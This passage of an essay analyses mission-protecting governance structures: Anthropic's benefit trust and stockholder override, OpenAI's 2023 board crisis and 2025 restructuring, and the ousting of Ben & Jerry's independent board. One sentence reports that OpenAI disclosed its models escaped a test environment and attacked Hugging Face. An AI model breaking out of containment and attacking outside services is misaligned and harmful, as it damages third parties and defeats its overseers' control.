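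A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post wondered why Anthropic had not used a charitable trust, which a state attorney general could have defended in court. One possible reason is that a charitable trust must have exclusively charitable purposes, and Anthropic's trustees must also consider stockholders' returns, which would be hard to describe as charity.

The agreement could impose a waiting period by requiring two votes a year apart before an override took effect. This would protect the trust from a decision made in anger after one cancelled release, and give the public time to hear the trustees' side. But a determined majority could wait out the year, and corrupt or incompetent trustees would have another year to do damage. A shorter delay, with an emergency exception that only a court could grant, would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

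A vote by people without a financial stake would deal most directly with the fear that stockholders will put profit first. Anthropic's Class E stock comes close to this, but most of the employees who hold it probably own other Anthropic stock or options. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls employees paid in equity "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about the social mission. Former trustees or an outside panel would be less conflicted, but someone would have to choose the panel, and critics could ask who had captured the people choosing it.

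In the 2024 thread, a commenter proposed giving each stockholder votes equal to the square root, or the logarithm, of their number of shares, which would limit the power of large holders. Suppose one investor holds 6,400 shares and 36 employees hold 100 each. Under the square-root rule, the investor would have 80 votes and each employee would have 10.

| Rule | Investor's share of the vote | Employees' share of the vote |
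|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 64% | 36% |
| Square root of each holding | 18% | 82% |
| Square root, after the investor splits its shares among 64 companies of its own | 64% | 36% |

The last row shows that an investor who can hide its shares behind enough small companies gets all its voting power back, a weakness the commenter had noticed. The suggested solution was to strip shares of their votes when their original owner transferred them, but that would be awkward for a company that wanted to sell voting stock to the public. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a sliding scale of votes in *Providence and Worcester Co. v. Baker* in 1977, so the law does not rule out the principle.

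None of these safeguards would remedy every failure and still be safe from abuse. A combination could do fairly well, with removal for cause to handle misconduct and deadlock, and an override with a delay and an independent vote to handle everything else. Honest mistakes by the trustees would then be slow to correct. Anthropic would have to decide whether those mistakes were a greater risk than stockholders removing a trust that was working.

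### The complaint that investors have too little power

Some scholars and investors have the opposite worry. Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians may do too much as well as too little. Trustees who answer to nobody could harm both investors and the mission, and they see Anthropic's override as a sensible protection against that. Fried told Gioino that even with the override, the trust can slow down a business in a fast-moving industry, because managers and investors need the agreement of the trust or its directors.

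Kahn reported in October 2026 that critics also believe the trust and the founders' extra votes would together leave public stockholders with little influence over strategy. The Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz called the trust opaque and contrasted it with most listed companies, where investors are in charge.

The offering may have made Fried and Reiter's concern more serious. They define investors as people who buy stock primarily for financial returns. The founders and employees do not fit that description well, even if many of them have become rich from their shares. If those two groups alone can carry out an override, investors in the paper's sense no longer can. The trustees would then have gone from partly insulated to almost fully insulated, at least from investors.

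Investors still have some indirect protection, because the founders and employees own a great deal of Anthropic stock and would suffer from a reckless decision by the trustees. Those who bought shares in November 2026 also knew, or could have known, the terms, and they paid about $94 billion for stock with very little voting power. That shows they accepted the terms, although many may have bought because they expected Anthropic to grow and gave its trust little thought.

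The two complaints are compatible. The trust may be too weak to resist the founders and too strong for outside investors to correct.

### What the 2026 changes did to the argument

Stein-Perlman's claim that stockholders can rewrite the trust without its consent still appears true on Mowshowitz's reading of the October registration statement. The terms are now public, so critics can no longer draw conclusions from Anthropic's silence about them. The filing also met one of Stein-Perlman's main demands, that Anthropic publish how the trust and its powers could change.

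His claim about who could assemble the votes needs the most revision, because outside investors probably no longer have any part in an override. An activist fund that bought a tenth of the company to get rid of the trust would still have to persuade the founders. There is therefore much less reason than in 2024 to fear that Amazon, Google or Wall Street could take over the trust.

The founders do have financial interests, however. Each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The pledge to give away 80% would leave each of them about $4 billion, and a higher share price would also mean more money for the causes they support. They could sincerely believe that a larger Anthropic would be better for the world, and might then see an override to protect the company's growth as a way to serve the mission.

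It is uncertain whether the stockholders would use the override, but the registration statement gives some idea of what could start a dispute. Mowshowitz read it to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and wants any such restraint to cover the whole industry. He also thought it played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If the trust's directors decided that Anthropic should stop training larger models even though its competitors would continue, they would be contradicting the founders' stated position, with a great deal of money at stake.

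In 2024 the fear was that investors would remove the trust to stop the founders and trustees from putting safety first. After the offering, a dispute over a pause would more likely set the trustees against the founders, with the employees deciding between them. The trust's power in that dispute would depend on how many employees thought the trustees were right about the danger and whether those employees felt free to vote that way.

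## What happened to mission guardians at other companies

Nearly all the people responsible for protecting the mission at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's lost their seats, even though investors or owners had no right to remove them. OpenAI's investors had no vote to do so in November 2023, when employees decided a dispute between these mission guardians and the chief executive. Unilever, which bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, was barred by contract from removing the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's.

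### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 its directors moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors, but they kept control of the subsidiary and continued to choose their own successors. According to Fried and Reiter, investors were warned that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft committed up to $13 billion and came to hold 49% of the subsidiary, but had no seat on the board.

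On paper, only the nonprofit's directors could remove one another. On 17 November 2023, after giving Microsoft a few minutes' notice, they dismissed Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They reportedly also feared that he was releasing products too quickly to be safe.

Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. An OpenAI executive told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, and one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 19 November the board appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and some of his colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who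 had dismissed Altman, also signed. On 22 November the board agreed to Altman's return as chief executive, and only one director, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

Nobody had voted the directors out, so they had no removal to challenge in court. They could lawfully have stayed, but a judge could not have forced 700 people to keep working for them. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Altman returned to OpenAI because of Microsoft, which was an investor and supplier, and because OpenAI could not replace its workforce. Microsoft's job offer also made the employees' threat to quit much more credible.

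The reversal took five days. A formal override might have taken longer, because stockholders' meetings usually require notice, and it might have failed. If votes had followed direct ownership, Microsoft's 49% would have fallen short of any supermajority, and the other 51% belonged to a holding company that the nonprofit controlled.

### OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, were an obstacle to the plan. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped its proposal to end the nonprofit's control. It completed a different restructuring on 28 October.

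The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the new corporation. It controls the corporation through Class N stock, which, unlike Anthropic's non-voting Class N, carries the sole power to appoint directors. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, lists this power among the conditions that Delaware's attorney general set for not objecting to the restructuring.

Stockholders other than the Foundation can remove directors but not appoint them. Removal takes two thirds of their votes, and they can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak because the Foundation chooses the replacements. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) raises more concern about it, because stockholders could use it against directors who put the mission first.

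OpenAI's stockholders cannot take away the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors without the Foundation's consent. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the Foundation's role in possible changes and when the attorney general must receive advance notice.

| Change | Foundation's role | Notice to California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
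| Amending the charter to end its sole right to appoint directors | Must approve | At least 21 days |
| Changing the corporation's mission | Must approve | At least 21 days |
| Issuing more Class N stock | Must approve | None listed |
| Giving up its Class N stock | Its board decides | None listed, unless this counts as a change of control |
| Materially changing the safety committee's authority | The committee belongs to its board | In advance, with no set period |

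Notice gives the attorney general time to act, though not a veto. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and take disputes about the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. He could also argue that the Foundation's directors breached their duties to the mission by consenting. The agreement ends only if both sides agree in writing.

The Foundation could presumably sue as a stockholder if the corporation ignored its Class N rights. If the Foundation's directors neglected the mission, the attorneys general could sue them, but no public official has similar power over Anthropic's trust.

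OpenAI's arrangement could still change by agreement. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the terms if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. OpenAI is reportedly planning a public offering in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive.

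There is some evidence that the guardians use their powers. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance.

But every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board in September 2026, so those directors would largely be supervising themselves. OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring a second director would serve only the nonprofit, but it had not yet named one. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation.

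In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about earlier failures of the same kind. OpenAI's guardians are harder to remove than Anthropic's trustees but less separate from the company they oversee.

### The independent board of Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, it agreed to a board of eleven on which it filled two seats. The other nine went to independent directors, called Class I directors, who elected their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for protecting its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways the board reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity.

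Unilever kept control of finance and operations and chose the chief executive after consulting board members. The independent directors could therefore forbid some actions, but they had no staff or budget to carry out a decision that Unilever opposed.

The merger agreement barred Unilever from removing a Class I director unless a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing, according to *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), a court exhibit from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that the company used to fund.

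For two decades the board and Unilever settled their conflicts in private. The board says its objection in 2008 persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory. Then in July 2021 the board decided to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever responded in 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territories. The board sued, settled that December, and sued again in November 2024 over how Unilever was carrying out the settlement.

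Unilever began an audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in April 2025 and an integrity investigation of Anuradha Mittal, the independent board's chair, that September, according to a timeline in BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). In June it had cut off the foundation's funding of about $5 million a year, saying the trustees were resisting basic oversight. The independent directors saw the audit and the investigation as attempts to weaken them.

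In December 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which changed the rules for Ben & Jerry's board. A new nine-year term limit that counted past service disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the board's eight members had left by late January, and that the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever. Mirza's *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (2026) reported the arrival of three new independent directors in August.

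Magnum defends the changes as good governance. It also accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued for defamation, alleging that the companies set out to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights. Even if Magnum is right about her, the term limit also disqualified two other directors without the written request that the merger agreement required for a removal. A court has yet to decide whether Magnum could lawfully avoid that requirement by changing who was eligible.

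On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the merger agreement lists all the board's powers, and that a right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's is not among them. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had joined the case in March, could not sue for the company either.

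The agreement entitles Ben & Jerry's to seek an injunction against a breach, but the parent company appoints the chief executive who runs Ben & Jerry's. The ruling therefore leaves the decision to sue with people who answer to the parent, the likely defendant.

The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over payments they say Unilever missed (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Magnum stressed in a statement that the judge had decided only whether the remaining claims could proceed, not whether they were right (Mishra, 2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*). By then the directors had been off the board for about seven months.

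### The argument that Anthropic's design is better

Fried and Reiter use these two histories to argue for an override, which they call a "kill switch". They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission could sharply conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the bodies that control those companies need profits to fund a school or medical research.

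Fried and Reiter warn that guardians may hurt investors and defeat their own mission at the same time. The Ben & Jerry's board wanted to stop sales of its ice cream in the West Bank, but the licensee ended up with permanent rights to sell it there. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, but he came back and most of them left. Several researchers known for their concern about safety left later. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at stake.

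They expect less trouble at Anthropic because its trustees may weigh stockholders' returns, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore them in safety decisions. The trust also lacks the OpenAI Foundation's vetoes and elects only a majority of the board. Under the certificate they examined, some decisions could also require approval from either the preferred stockholders' director or 61% of the board. The trust's four directors make up only 57% of the seven-member board.

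They think the override matters mainly because it should deter trustees from behaving unreasonably. In their view, a supermajority would be unlikely to remove trustees who were protecting humanity from a real danger, partly because stockholders would fear public criticism or government intervention. Stockholders would be more willing to act against trustees whom most people thought unreasonable, and trustees who knew this would be more careful.

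This works only if stockholders can tell a real danger from a false alarm, which is hardest when a lucrative model has ambiguous test results. Fried and Reiter accept that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little. By "better" they mainly mean less risky for investors, and they do not claim to know which design is better for society.

Their evidence of harm to investors is also uneven. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the 2021 announcement, but it published disappointing financial results around the same time. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, but did not say which side had hired him.

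Ben & Jerry's is a poor test of a supermajority rule because Unilever owned the whole company and could have met any threshold alone. An override would have let Unilever dismiss the board in 2008 over the factory, or in 2021. A high threshold protects guardians only when the votes belong to several parties who might disagree.

Fried and Reiter also wrote before the public offering. They expected it to dilute the co-founders and make it harder for them to block an override. Instead, the offering strengthened the co-founders' position, and it probably ended the special role of the preferred stockholders' director. The paper's case for an override is much less relevant if investors can no longer use the override.

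### Lessons for Anthropic

Neither OpenAI in 2023 nor Ben & Jerry's had an override, and both lost most of their guardians. That is good evidence that the lack of an override does not make guardians safe. It is much weaker evidence about whether having one helps, because nobody has used Anthropic's and the trustees have not publicly fought the stockholders who could. Fried and Reiter admit that they do not know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis. The override may have deterred one, or the company may just be too young to have had one.

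Two cases are also too few to show how often guardians fail. Both became famous because they failed publicly, while a board that quietly persuaded management to delay a product would attract little attention. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement would have looked like a success in 2020.

OpenAI's experience probably applies quite directly to Anthropic. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave for a competitor whether or not they had the votes for an override. Deleting the override from the trust agreement would not remove that threat, and raising the override's threshold might make the trust's opponents more inclined to threaten to leave. Employees could also threaten to leave if the founders tried to override trustees the employees trusted.

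The trust is in a stronger legal position than the Ben & Jerry's directors were, because the directors it elects could have Anthropic itself go to court, at least until an override led to their replacement.

Magnum's term limit suggests a less obvious risk to the trust: stockholders could use a bylaw to disqualify the directors it elects. Delaware law lets bylaws set qualifications for directors. Stockholders can normally amend the bylaws by majority vote, and the founders now hold a majority of the votes. Such a bylaw could achieve part of what an override would without amending the trust agreement. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation had provisions protecting the trust's right to elect directors when Fried and Reiter examined it, and a Delaware court would not uphold a bylaw that conflicted with the certificate. The trust's protection from this tactic therefore depends on whether the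 certificate adopted for the offering kept those provisions.
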